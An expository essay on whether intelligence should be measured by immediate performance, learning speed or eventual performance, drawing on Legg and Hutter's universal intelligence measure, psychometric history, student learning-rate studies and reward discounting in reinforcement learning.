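# Learning quickly or performing now: time scales in the definition of intelligence

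## Performing at once, after learning, or eventually

Neither psychology nor artificial intelligence research has an agreed definition of intelligence, and part of the disagreement is about time. An agent is anything that acts to reach a goal, such as a person or a computer program. Someone comparing two agents could measure how well each does at the first attempt (immediate performance), how fast it improves (speed of learning), or the level it reaches in the end, however long that takes (eventual performance). These measures can rank the agents differently. For example, a seasoned club chess player may beat a gifted beginner for two years and then start to lose.

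In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which proposes a mathematical measure of machine intelligence, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The question arose from the psychologist Herbert Woodrow's definition of intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity", which they found in Robert Sternberg's *Handbook of Intelligence*. Woodrow's definition counts only the ability to gain new abilities, not the abilities a person already has. By that definition, children look very intelligent, because they adapt to new situations quickly. But a child also makes mistakes, including mistakes of reasoning, that an adult would know to avoid, so one could equally hold that the child's intelligence is low now and will grow.

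Many others shared Woodrow's view. Guilford (1967), in *The Nature of Human Intelligence*, called the ability to learn the leading historical conception of intelligence. In *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, a 1921 symposium in the *Journal of Educational Psychology*, Colvin equated intelligence with the capacity to learn, and added that a person has it in so far as he "has learned, or can learn" to adjust to his environment. The "or" obscures a conflict between two criteria, since "has learned" favours the adult and "can learn" favours the child. Rudolf Pintner, in the same symposium, emphasised ease and rapidity in adjusting to new situations.

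Definitions of intelligence still vary widely. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers about seventy. The psychologist V. A. C. Henmon included both the capacity for knowledge and the knowledge a person already has. Among AI researchers, Roger Schank defined intelligence as getting better over time, while Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum defined it as the power to rapidly find an adequate solution among an immense number of candidates.

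Whether an adult outscores a child depends on whether we compare raw scores or ranks within an age group. Edwin Boring reported in his 1923 article *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that children's scores rise until about the age of fourteen on average, while each child keeps roughly the same rank among the others. The adult therefore has the higher raw score, but a bright six-year-old may rank higher among six-year-olds than the adult does among adults. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2013), however, observe in *On potential cognitive abilities in the machine kingdom* that people usually judge animals, including humans, on what they could become, and that "potential ability" usually means how quickly and how probably a creature will attain the ability.

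### The argument for speed of learning

Legg and Hutter think the disagreement is about time scale, specifically whether an agent must handle a task immediately, after a short period in which it can learn, or only eventually. They reject the first and last standards. They argue that dealing with a difficult problem immediately is a matter of experience rather than intelligence, and that solving it in the very long run might take little intelligence, since an agent that tries a vast number of possible solutions may find one that works. They conclude that intelligence seems to be the ability to adapt and learn as quickly as the problem allows.

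The qualification about the problem matters because some problems take any agent time to learn. Nobody can tell from a single toss, for example, whether a coin is biased. An agent that needs thirty tosses to find out may be learning about as fast as anyone could, so it would be unreasonable to penalize it for needing more than one.

The premise about experience fits many cases. A doctor who names a rash at a glance has probably seen hundreds of rashes. But people also solve unfamiliar kinds of puzzles at first sight, and memory of the answer cannot explain that. Legg and Hutter describe one such test, Raven's progressive matrices, in which the subject picks the shape that continues a pattern. They note that success depends on spotting abstract patterns rather than on knowledge. A defender of the premise could reply that the solver still brings learned habits to the puzzle. Colvin held that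 even sustained logical thought is a habit people acquire through learning. This reply preserves the premise, but if all reasoning counts as experience, "intelligence" has little left to refer to.

A weaker version of the premise still holds. Immediate success alone does not show whether the agent remembered, reasoned or was lucky. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to them one by one and asks "Yes or No?", handing over the note for every yes. After a dozen rounds, any sensible player says yes each time. In the thirteenth round, the questioner shoots whoever says yes. A player who never spotted the pattern might say no and live, but nobody would call that player the more intelligent one.

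Legg and Hutter do not hold firmly to the premise either. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up every reply in a giant table, and critics have used this example against any test that considers only behaviour. Legg and Hutter answer that they do not care how an agent produces its results, so long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments. They would accept even a giant table that met this condition, though it would succeed immediately and without learning.

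The premise about the long run has a different weakness, because whether blind trial can succeed depends on the size of the problem and the time available. A lock with ten two-way switches has 1,024 settings, and someone could open it in an afternoon by trying them all. A lock with a hundred switches has about 10³⁰ settings, and a machine that tried a billion every second would need some 40 trillion years to get through them. If "eventually" means in unlimited time, blind trial may well suffice, and eventual success shows little. If it means within any period that someone could wait, an agent that opens the larger lock must have found something better than blind trial, so its success is good evidence of intelligence. Legg and Hutter wrote only that long-run success "might not" require much intelligence, which is defensible for small problems and for unlimited time.

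*Cognitive Development and Potential* (Hernández-Orallo, 2017) takes the infinite-patience reading to its limit by asking whether a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program) could acquire any ability if speed is ignored. If it could, eventual performance would not distinguish between general-purpose computers. The chapter opens with a remark by Charles Spearman, the psychologist who introduced the idea of a general factor in intelligence. Spearman said that the factor behaves like an energy, but that "power" would be the better word, and power is energy divided by time. His remark resembles the conclusion Legg and Hutter reached some eighty years later.

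### Whether the conclusion follows

The conclusion does not strictly follow. Even if both premises were true, they would show only that immediate and eventual performance are poor evidence of intelligence when taken alone. Present ability could still be part of intelligence. A definition could count both what an agent can do now and how fast it learns, as Henmon's did.

Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, takes nearly the opposite position. He defines intelligence as the ability to take some examples of a concept and generate more examples of the same concept. By this definition, a language model that reliably answers some class of problems correctly is still intelligent in that domain after its parameters are frozen and its computation is made fully deterministic, even though it can no longer learn anything. So are systems that work by memorising or by exhaustive enumeration,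 provided the output is right. Ng treats what an agent can do at a given moment (its synchronic capability) and its power to move on to new concepts (its diachronic capability) as separate dimensions. Someone who shares his intuition about the frozen model will accept neither of Legg and Hutter's premises, and it is hard to see what fact could change that person's mind.

"Quickly" is also ambiguous. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) describes two students. One learns fast until mastering 90 per cent of the material, then slows down. The other starts slowly but is the faster learner from that point on. Which of them learns more quickly depends on when one measures, and most things worth learning have no natural end point. So a definition based on speed brings back the question of time scale that it was meant to remove.

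Chen also objects that children learn better than adults, so defining intelligence by learning efficiency would imply that human intelligence declines with age, contrary to the ordinary meaning of the word. This objection seems weaker. It requires children to have the advantage in most kinds of learning, and an adult will usually learn the rules of a new card game well before a four-year-old does. The objection also applies more strongly to Woodrow's definition than to Legg and Hutter's, which is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Under their definition, any knowledge that helps an adult achieve the goals counts toward the adult's intelligence.

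An example from 1915 suggests that people admire more than speed in a learner. *On the Relation of Intelligence to Efficiency*, an article in the journal *Psychological Clinic*, describes two hypothetical people who practise adding columns of figures. They practise equally often and start and finish at the same level, but one has the best available teaching and the other has none. The article rates the untaught person as more competent, though both learned at the same speed, because the other drew on a teacher's knowledge.

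Legg and Hutter concede that it is difficult to argue that any definition of intelligence is objectively the correct one, so their preference for fast learning is best read as a reasonable choice among several. It explains why neither a memorised answer nor a blind search impresses people much. But by this standard, an expert who has stopped learning and is still very good gets little credit.

### Agents, environments and cycles

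To define "at once" and "quickly" precisely, we need a way to measure them. Legg and Hutter use the standard setting from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. An agent sends actions to an environment, which is whatever the agent interacts with, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. The reward is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the agent is doing. Each exchange is a cycle, and the record of all exchanges so far is the history. Formally, the agent is just a rule that takes the history and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action. The environment is a rule that takes the history and gives probabilities for the next observation and reward. What goes on inside the agent does not matter, so it could be a learning program or a person pressing buttons.

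The reward takes the place of an explanation of the goal. A trainer cannot tell a dog in words what trick to do, or assume that a machine understands instructions, so the trainer rewards the right behaviour and lets the learner work out the rest. Legg and Hutter admit, in discussing animals, that this mixes up finding out what the task is with solving it. An agent in its first cycle may have no way to know what its goal is. Their premise about experience is therefore more plausible inside the formal setting than outside it, where someone can state the question when presenting a puzzle.

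Their example is a game with two 50-cent coins. In each cycle both coins are tossed, and before they settle the player guesses the number of heads: 0, 1 or 2. A correct guess wins the coins, a reward of $1, and a wrong guess wins nothing. The observation is how the coins landed. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time, so the best policy is to always guess 1, which wins an average of 50 cents a cycle. If the coins are biased, 0 or 2 may be the better guess. For 2 to be better, each coin has to land heads more than two times in three. An intelligent player would notice the bias after a while and switch.

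An example with invented numbers shows how the standards differ. Three agents play a game with two coins that each land heads 90 per cent of the time, so a toss gives two heads 81 per cent of the time and exactly one head 18 per cent of the time.

| Agent | Average total after 100 cycles | Average per cycle in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Always guesses 2 | $81.00 | $0.81 |
| Guesses 1, notices the bias after 10 cycles, switches to 2 | $74.70 | $0.81 |
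| Guesses 1, notices the bias after 10,000 cycles, switches to 2 | $18.00 | $0.81 |

Eventual performance does not distinguish the three agents. Immediate performance ranks the agent that always guesses 2 first, although it learns nothing. With fair coins, that agent would average 25 cents a cycle forever, while the other two would average 50. Its failure to learn shows only when it is tested on more than one game, which is a large part of why Legg and Hutter insist on a wide range of environments.

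Time in this setting is measured in cycles, not seconds, so an agent can think for a minute or a century between two actions without lowering its score. Legg and Hutter say that their measure does not test how efficiently an agent uses computing power, but does test how quickly it learns from past data, so that a fast learner is "data efficient". The brute-force searcher therefore uses up a cycle for each wrong setting it has to try on the lock itself, but none if it can work through the settings in its head.

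### Why simple environments get more weight

Measuring intelligence across many environments requires deciding how much each one counts. Legg and Hutter allow every environment that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance. There are infinitely many of these, so equal positive weights could not add up to a finite total. They set the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data.

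Intelligence tests already rely on a preference for simpler rules. Almost everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. People say 10 because "add two each time" is much simpler, and the people who mark the test agree.

Legg and Hutter measure simplicity with Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object on a fixed reference computer. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long random string has high complexity because usually no program much shorter than the string will print it. Changing the reference computer changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, whatever the object. The serious drawback is that no program can compute K for every object,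 so anyone who wants actual numbers has to approximate.

An environment's weight is 2 to the power −K, where K is the length in bits of its shortest description. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10. The weight depends on the environment's complexity, not its difficulty. Legg and Hutter imagine an extremely complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so it has a tiny weight even though an agent can perform perfectly in it by doing nothing.

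This weighting affects how quickly an agent learns, because early in any interaction the history is short and many hypotheses fit it. Averaged over environments weighted this way, an agent that favors simple hypotheses will tend to be right sooner than one that favors strange ones. The same preference lets a person answer 10 without having seen the puzzle before. But the agent has this preference before its first cycle, so even the ideal fast learner starts with a built-in assumption.

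*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the measure's weights. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses the measure as a theoretical scale for human-level and superhuman AI, without trying to mark the exact point where one becomes the other.

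## Learning speed and present ability in human intelligence testing

Most intelligence tests score what a person can do when tested, but psychologists have often treated the results as a measure of how well the person learns. Whether this is justified depends partly on how testers calculate the score and partly on whether high scorers learn faster than other people.

### Mental age and the intelligence quotient

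Alfred Binet's 1905 test, the first modern intelligence test, consisted of thirty short tasks such as naming parts of the body, counting coins and remembering digits. Binet compared each child's result with those of other children of the same age. The German psychologist William Stern then turned this comparison into a single number, the intelligence quotient or IQ. As Legg and Hutter describe it, the tester estimates the child's mental age, which is the age at which an average child would do equally well, divides it by the child's actual age and multiplies by 100. A ten-year-old who performs like an average twelve-year-old therefore has an IQ of 120.

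Stern's quotient is a kind of speed, since it divides a child's mental age by the child's actual age. The ten-year-old in the example has gained 1.2 years of mental age for every year lived. But this is an average over the child's whole life, so it changes slowly when the child starts learning faster or slower. Suppose a ten-year-old who has never been to school has a mental age of eight, which gives a quotient of 80. The child then starts school and gains two years of mental age in one year, twice the normal speed. At eleven the quotient is 91, which is still below average, although the child is now learning faster than almost anyone in the class.

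The quotient makes no sense for adults. If average scores stop rising at about fourteen, as Boring reported, an average person of 28 would have an IQ of 50. Testers have since dropped the division and now compare people with others of their own age. They scale the results so that the average is 100 and, in the United States, the standard deviation is 15. A score of 115 is better than those of about 84 per cent of people of the same age. A modern IQ is therefore a rank in present performance among people of the same age, and a person can keep the same IQ from twenty to seventy while the underlying abilities rise and fall.

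### Fluid and crystallized intelligence

The psychologist Raymond Cattell divided general intelligence into fluid intelligence, a flexible ability to deal with new problems and complexity, and crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skill a person has acquired. Completing an unfamiliar pattern of shapes draws mainly on fluid intelligence, while defining a rare word draws mainly on crystallized intelligence. Legg and Hutter note that adolescents may match adults in fluid intelligence but usually have less crystallized intelligence because they have had less experience. They think the distinction matters because each kind is something people mean by "intelligence".

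The two halves age differently. In 2015 Joshua Hartshorne and Laura Germine published results from nearly 50,000 people who took cognitive tests online. Speed at matching symbols to digits peaked at about eighteen or nineteen. Short-term memory peaked at about twenty-five and began to fall at about thirty-five, while vocabulary was still growing among people in their sixties. This comparison is imperfect because the sixty-year-olds went to different schools from the twenty-year-olds, and sixty-year-olds who take online tests for fun may not be typical.

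Studies that follow the same people for years avoid part of this problem. Elliot Tucker-Drob and colleagues analysed two large ones in 2022. On average, fluid abilities fell throughout adulthood and crystallized abilities rose into old age. But people who lost the most fluid ability tended to gain the least knowledge, and some of them lost knowledge too. This fits Cattell's view that people build up crystallized intelligence by applying fluid intelligence to their experience. It also fits a simpler explanation, that an ageing brain gets worse at everything and lifelong reading makes some of the decline harder to see.

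A standard test of fluid intelligence measures immediate performance on unfamiliar problems. The person sees each problem once, answers it and moves on without hearing whether the answer was right. It is therefore a mistake to equate fluid intelligence with speed of learning, even if crystallized intelligence is equated with experience. Someone who scores well may also learn quickly, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

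### Static and dynamic tests

Legg and Hutter call a test static if it scores a person's knowledge and ability to solve one-off problems, as the Stanford-Binet, the Wechsler scales and Raven's matrices do. In a dynamic test, the tester also acts as a teacher, giving feedback after each problem, and the score depends on how well the person uses that feedback.

They prefer dynamic tests for reasons of fairness as well as theory. Good learners usually end up knowing more, so a static test will often identify them. But it doesn't reliably identify good learners who have had little chance to learn. A person with a great capacity to learn and three years of schooling may know less than a mediocre learner with fifteen. If intelligence is the capacity to learn, it is a mistake to call the first person unintelligent.

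They concede that dynamic tests are not well established. Each requires much more contact between the tester and the person tested, which makes it expensive and lets the tester's biases affect the result more. They hope to avoid both problems for machines by automating the tester.

Another difficulty is that, elsewhere in the same article, they require a good test to be repeatable, so that a person who takes it again soon afterwards does not do much better. This is sensible for a static test, where improvement on a second attempt distorts the score, but a dynamic test is meant to measure improvement. Its designer therefore needs people to improve during the test but not from one test to the next, which in practice means preparing several sets of equally difficult material that nobody has seen.

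Teaching during the test does not remove the effect of earlier schooling. A dynamic test reduces the advantage of knowing more facts, but someone who has spent years in classrooms has also practised listening to corrections and acting on them, and so may be better at learning from the teaching in the test.

### Test scores and gains from practice

If intelligence were the ability to learn, people with high scores should improve most when they practise a task. Herbert Woodrow, who defined intelligence as the capacity to acquire capacity, spent years testing this. In *The Relation Between Abilities and Improvement with Practice* (Woodrow, 1938), he tried to find which abilities a task depends on before and after practice, and which of them predict the gain. Practice might, for example, make a task depend more on speed, or more on Spearman's proposed general factor.

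Woodrow reviewed the evidence in a 1946 article called "The Ability to Learn". People's gains from practice were only weakly related to their intelligence scores. Their gains on one task were also only weakly related to their gains on another, so there seemed to be no general ability to learn that a test could measure. He concluded that the ability to learn could not be what intelligence tests measure, which was hard to reconcile with his own definition of intelligence.

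Other psychologists came to treat the link between intelligence and learning as a matter of definition. Gagné (1967), in *Learning and Individual Differences*, wrote that one can call intelligence "learning ability" only "by arbitrary definition". Jensen (1977) offered a reason why the two ideas had developed separately. He imagined a man who could observe only his own thoughts and behaviour. He would see his skills improve with practice and might work out a decent theory of learning and memory, but he would probably never think of intelligence, because he could not tell whether he had much or little of it. Learning is visible as a change within one person, while intelligence, as psychologists measure it, is a difference between people.

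Woodrow's evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because it relied on gain scores. A gain score is a person's result after practice minus the result before. Each result contains some luck, and subtraction removes much of what the two have in common while keeping the luck from both. When the two sets of results are equally spread out and equally reliable, the reliability of the gain is

(r − c) / (1 − c),

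where r is the reliability of each test (roughly, how closely two versions of it agree) and c is the correlation between the results before and after practice. With r = 0.9 and c = 0.8, both ordinary values, the reliability of the gain is only 0.5. Now suppose that intelligence and true gain correlate at 0.5, and that the intelligence test has a reliability of 0.9. A researcher would then observe a correlation of about 0.34, and in a small sample might easily find nothing.

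Two further faults work against high scorers. Someone who has bad luck on the first test starts too low and so appears to gain more, which makes low starters look like fast learners. Someone who begins near the top of the scale has little room to improve. Lee Cronbach and Lita Furby argued against gain scores in 1970 and advised researchers to frame their questions differently. David Rogosa and colleagues replied in 1982 that the formula gives a low reliability mainly when people really do gain by similar amounts, so there is little difference to detect. Woodrow's weak correlations could therefore mean that intelligence is unrelated to learning, that his measure was too noisy to detect the relation, or that people who practise the same task differ little in how fast they improve.

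### Do students learn at the same rate?

Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) found strong support for that last possibility in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*. They analysed 1.3 million answers that nearly 7,000 students had given to online practice systems. The 27 datasets covered mathematics, science and language courses from elementary school to college.

Instead of subtracting one score from another, they fitted a line to each student's whole record of practice. They first sorted the questions by the skill each one required. For each skill, their model is

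log-odds of a correct answer = starting level + learning rate × number of earlier attempts.

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of being right and the chance of being wrong. An even chance gives 0, and an 80 per cent chance gives about 1.4. In the model, the starting level and the learning rate each have one part for the average, one for the student and one for the skill, so a hard skill need not make a student look slow. Estimating the starting level and learning rate together avoids some of the problems with gain scores.

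Students began at about 65 per cent correct, even though lectures or readings had usually come first. The lower half started at about 55 per cent and the upper half at about 75. But most students improved at nearly the same rate, about 2.5 percentage points per attempt. Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, illustrate the contrast with the number of attempts a student needs to reach 80 per cent. A student at the 25th percentile for starting level needs about 13 attempts, and one at the 75th needs about 4. Students at the same percentiles for learning rate need about 8 and 7 attempts.

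If this is right, differences in attainment come mostly from how much practice people have already had, and present ability would be almost no guide to how fast a person learns.

Other researchers have found the same pattern with the same kind of model. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali (2024), in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, found it among more than 15,000 students who used a mathematics tutor from the researchers' employer. The differences in learning rate varied by topic, though. The gap between students at the 25th and 75th percentiles was about 4 per cent of the average learning rate in one topic on area and about 26 per cent in one on parallelograms. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not*, which covers 612,000 interactions with a college chemistry course, reports that students' preparation in mathematics affected where they started but hardly affected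 how fast they learned.

Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale*, report much the same for 7,161 users of their own company's app, in which a language model writes the exercises. The result is weaker evidence than one might expect from so many users, because half of them practised no more than three skills. When a statistical model of this type has little data on a student, it pulls that student's estimated rate towards the average, so some of the similarity in rates may come from the method.

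### Objections to the regularity

Skycak argues in *Critique of Paper* that students' learning rates differ more than the study's language suggests, and a rough calculation supports him. The average learning rate was about 0.09 log-odds per attempt. When Lee and colleagues refitted the model to 26 of the 27 datasets, the typical standard deviation between students was 0.025. On those figures, a student one standard deviation above the average learns nearly 1.8 times as fast as a student one standard deviation below it. This difference may hardly show over ten attempts at an easy skill, but it could matter a great deal over a school career if it persists.

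Lee and colleagues also found that the estimated spread in learning rates depends on which attempts are included. Some students had tried a skill five times and others three hundred times. In one dataset, the 16 per cent of practice records that ran past ten attempts supplied 80 per cent of all the answers. Learning usually slows as people approach mastery, so a straight line fitted to three hundred attempts is much flatter than one fitted to the first ten. When Lee and colleagues kept only the first ten attempts, the estimated spread in learning rates rose in 18 of the 20 datasets they could use, with a median increase of 118 per cent. The spread in starting levels barely changed. They also separated short practice records from long ones in nine datasets, and students' learning rates differed more in the short records in every case.

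Who learns faster, and by how much, depends on the stretch of learning one looks at, in these real data as with Chen's two students. Lee and colleagues are careful not to claim that students really differ greatly. The early attempts are not a truer measure than later ones, and the question remains open.

Skycak's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the model treats everything a student can do at the first practice question as starting knowledge, even though a lesson has usually come before that question. The model gives the same high starting level to a student who understood the lesson at once and a student who already knew the material, so it counts some fast learning as prior knowledge. If the quickest students do much of their learning before the first question, their learning rates afterwards may look ordinary.

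The setting also limits how far the result applies. In Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner*, Koedinger says that all the systems in the study create favourable conditions for learning, with active students and immediate feedback. These systems do part of the learner's work by breaking a subject into small skills and pointing out each mistake. People might differ much more when they have to work out for themselves what to learn. The model also counts attempts rather than minutes, much as Legg and Hutter count cycles, so a student who takes five minutes over each question can have the same learning rate as one who takes thirty seconds.

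### Stable differences between learners

Zerr, Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Efficiency*, asked 281 adults to learn the English meanings of 45 Lithuanian words. They excluded anyone who already knew some Lithuanian, so a head start could not be mistaken for fast learning. Participants saw each pair for four seconds and then took a test, with the right answer shown after each response. Words they got right dropped out, and testing continued until they had recalled every word once. The number of rounds this took was the measure of learning speed.

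The fastest quarter needed six rounds or fewer and the slowest quarter needed ten or more. These differences lasted. When the same people learned a new list about thirty hours later, their two speeds correlated at 0.68. In a second study, the correlation was 0.70 for 46 people who returned after about three years. Fast learners also remembered more afterwards, although they had spent less time with the words.

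The first test is especially useful for judging Skycak's objection. After seeing the list once, a quarter of the participants recalled five words or fewer, and another quarter recalled twelve or more. In Koedinger's model, that gap would have counted as a difference in starting level, even though none of the participants had known any of the words a few minutes earlier.

In the second study, Zerr and colleagues also gave 92 people an intelligence test. Its scores correlated at 0.43 with a combined measure of learning and retention, and people with higher scores needed fewer rounds (a correlation of −0.46). These correlations are clearly stronger than one would expect from Woodrow's review, but intelligence scores still account for only about a fifth of the variation in learning speed.

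Memorising word pairs is a narrow kind of learning. *Are Efficient Learners of Verbal Stimuli Also Efficient and Precise Learners of Visuospatial Stimuli?* reports experiments with 231 people in which quick learners also tended to have good retention for several types of material. However, *An Individual's Rate of Forgetting is Stable Over Time but Differs Across Materials* (2016) found that the same person forgets some materials faster than others, which gives some support to Woodrow's doubt that one number could describe a person's learning in general.

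### The case of H.M.

Henry Molaison, the patient known as H.M., shows how much test scores and the ability to learn can diverge. In 1953, when Molaison was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both of his temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, to treat severe epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could hardly form lasting memories of facts or events, and he did not recognise people he had met many times since the operation.

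Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner reported in 1957 that his IQ had been 104 before the operation and was 112 nearly two years after it. On a memory test with an average of 100, he scored 67. In part of that test he had to learn pairs of words, much as Zerr's participants did. He scored zero on the hard pairs, even after repetition.

An intelligence test could miss the damage because its questions do not require forming lasting new memories. H.M. could define words he had learned before 1953. He could also hold a problem in mind and reason about it as long as nothing distracted him. This was enough for most test questions, since few take more than a couple of minutes. A dynamic test with a pause between the lesson and the next problem would have exposed the loss.

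He could still acquire some capacities, however, to use Woodrow's phrase. Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He made fewer mistakes over three days of practice, but each day he had no memory of having tried the task before, so he did not know he had acquired the skill.

H.M. could therefore use new information for minutes but could seldom build on it over the years. If Cattell was right that people turn fluid intelligence into knowledge by applying it to experience, they also need a memory that keeps the results. H.M. could still reason, but he added very little to his knowledge of the world in the 55 years between the operation and his death in 2008. His IQ suggests that his intelligence survived, which would mean that a person can be intelligent while learning almost nothing that lasts. Defining intelligence as fast learning implies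 instead that he lost much of it in the operation.

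## How weights on early and late reward rank two agents

Giving an agent a single score requires adding up rewards that arrive at different times, and therefore deciding how much weight a reward in cycle 5 gets relative to one in cycle 5,000. The pattern of these weights is a temporal preference. Changing it can reverse the ranking of two agents even though neither behaves differently.

### A quick agent and a thorough one

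Legg and Hutter compare two agents in the same environment. Agent A quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 in every cycle. Agent B spends 80 cycles learning what its actions do, earning only 0.2 per cycle on average, and then knows how to earn 1.0 in every cycle. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that A earns 0.9 from the first cycle.

After 100 cycles A has earned 90 and B has earned 36. B earns 0.7 less per cycle than A while it explores, so after 80 cycles it is 56 behind. From then on it gains 0.1 per cycle on A, so it catches up 560 cycles later, at cycle 640, when each has earned 576. After 1,000 cycles B leads by 936 to 900, and its lead keeps growing.

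According to Legg and Hutter, which agent is better depends on how we value reward in the near future relative to reward further off. An employer hiring for two weeks would want A, while one hiring for twenty years would want B.

Their own conclusion, that intelligence is adapting as quickly as the problem allows, doesn't settle the ranking either. The example leaves open whether any agent could have found the reward of 1.0 in fewer than 80 cycles, and the two agents' totals are the same either way. If none could, B learned as fast as possible and A settled too early for a lower reward, but if a good learner needs only ten cycles, B is slow.

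The simplest way to choose between A and B is to compare their total reward after a fixed number of cycles. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, sees two problems with this. People often don't know in advance how long they will run a system, since that may depend on how well it does. The total also doesn't depend on when rewards arrive, so an agent that earns everything in the first half of its life ties with one that earns the same amount in the second half.

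### Geometric discounting

The standard alternative is geometric discounting, which the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1937. It multiplies a reward i cycles ahead by γ^i, where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. In Legg and Hutter's example, γ is 0.95, so a reward of 0.7 counts as about 0.42 if it is ten cycles away and little more than 0.004 if it is a hundred cycles away.

An agent's value in an environment is then

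V = (1/Γ) × E(γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …), with Γ = γ + γ² + γ³ + …

Here r₁ is the reward in the first cycle, r₂ the reward in the second, and so on. E is the expected value, the average over all possible random outcomes weighted by their probability. Dividing by Γ makes the weights add up to 1, so an agent that earns the same reward in every cycle scores exactly that reward. A therefore scores 0.9 whatever γ is.

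B's score takes one more step. The weights on all the cycles after the 80th add up to γ^80, which leaves 1 − γ^80 for the first 80. B earns 0.2 in the early cycles and 1.0 in the later ones, so its score is

0.2 × (1 − γ^80) + 1.0 × γ^80 = 0.2 + 0.8γ^80.

This is more than 0.9 only if γ^80 is more than 0.875, which requires γ to be above about 0.9983.

| γ | Weight on cycles after the 80th | A's score | B's score |
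|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2% | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 45% | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 0.998 | 85% | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 0.999 | 92% | 0.90 | 0.94 |

A tester who uses 0.998 will therefore rank A first, and one who uses 0.999 will rank B first. Both numbers seem to mean "very patient", and it is hard to imagine an argument about the nature of intelligence that would support one and rule out the other.

### The effective horizon

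A value of γ is easier to interpret as a number of cycles. Legg and Hutter use 1/(1 − γ), which they call the effective horizon. For γ = 0.95 this is 20 cycles, and they say that an agent with this discount will not plan much further ahead than that. At the γ where A and B tie, the horizon is about 600 cycles. This is close to the 640 cycles at which their plain totals meet, as expected, since B needs roughly that long to make up the reward it lost while exploring.

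The horizon is a rule of thumb. With γ = 0.95, about 36 per cent of the weight lies beyond the 20-cycle horizon. Hutter puts the horizon where half the weight is left, which here is after 14 cycles. In the thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the horizon depends on how much weight one chooses to ignore, and ignoring the last 5 per cent gives 59 cycles. All three horizons describe the same discount, and none of them changes as the agent ages.

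Hutter points out that geometric discounting seems to avoid an arbitrary lifetime or horizon, but that this is an illusion.

Legg and Hutter reject any fixed horizon for a measure of intelligence because, for every horizon, some task needs a longer one. They say that looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. The same problem arises when γ is fixed. With γ = 0.999, B beats A. If B had needed 134 cycles of exploration instead of 80, it would have lost, despite earning more than A in every cycle from the 135th onwards. A higher γ would put B ahead again, but an agent that explored for long enough would still lose to A.

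A short horizon also affects what the best-scoring agent will do. Hutter mentions bandit problems, in which a player chooses repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts. For any γ below 1, a player who maximises discounted reward perfectly can still get stuck on an inferior machine. Searching for the better one means giving up some expected reward now, and beyond some point the discounted future gain is too small to make up for it.

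In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) varied only the discount factor, γ, of a simulated agent. The agent had an exact model of its environment, so it had nothing to learn. In each of 200 cycles it could take a reward of 4 immediately or continue along a route that gave 1,000 after six steps. With γ at 0.4 or below, it always took the small reward and received 792 in total. With γ at 0.6 or above, it always followed the route and received 33,000. At 0.5 it switched between the two.

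The exact boundary in this experiment is unreliable because the agent planned by sampling possible futures at random. A direct calculation for the same game puts the switch at about 0.36. Still, the same agent, with the same knowledge and planning method, earned about forty times as much reward under one discount as under another. Anyone inferring intelligence from total reward alone could easily mistake an agent's impatience for a lack of intelligence.

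Legg and Hutter also object that a formula containing γ gives a different definition of machine intelligence for each value of γ, when they want a single definition. They first consider a discount that has no fixed horizon, but eventually drop the discount and limit the total reward an environment can give.

### Quadratic discounting

Quadratic discounting replaces γ^i with 1/i², where i is the number of the cycle. The weights 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on add up to about 1.64, so dividing by this total gives a score between 0 and 1, as before. Geometric weights shrink by the same proportion every cycle, but quadratic weights shrink by a smaller proportion each time. The second cycle counts a quarter as much as the first, while cycle 101 counts 98 per cent as much as cycle 100.

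As a result, the horizon grows with the agent's age. This is easiest to check with a similar weighting that Hutter also uses, 1/(i(i + 1)), which equals 1/i − 1/(i + 1). When we add these weights from cycle k onwards, everything cancels except the first term, so the total is 1/k. The total from cycle 2k onwards is half that, 1/(2k). An agent of age k therefore has half of its remaining weight in the next k cycles. Hutter finds this appealing because people aged k years usually don't seem to plan for more than about the next k years. The comparison works better for young people, since few people of eighty plan eighty years ahead.

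Hutter recommends this discount because it doesn't require choosing a global time scale in advance. But it heavily favours early reward when applied to A and B from their first cycle. The first cycle has 61 per cent of the weight, and the first ten have 94 per cent. Less than 1 per cent lies beyond the 80th cycle, so B scores only about 0.21 and A ranks well above it, even if B goes on earning more than A for a billion cycles.

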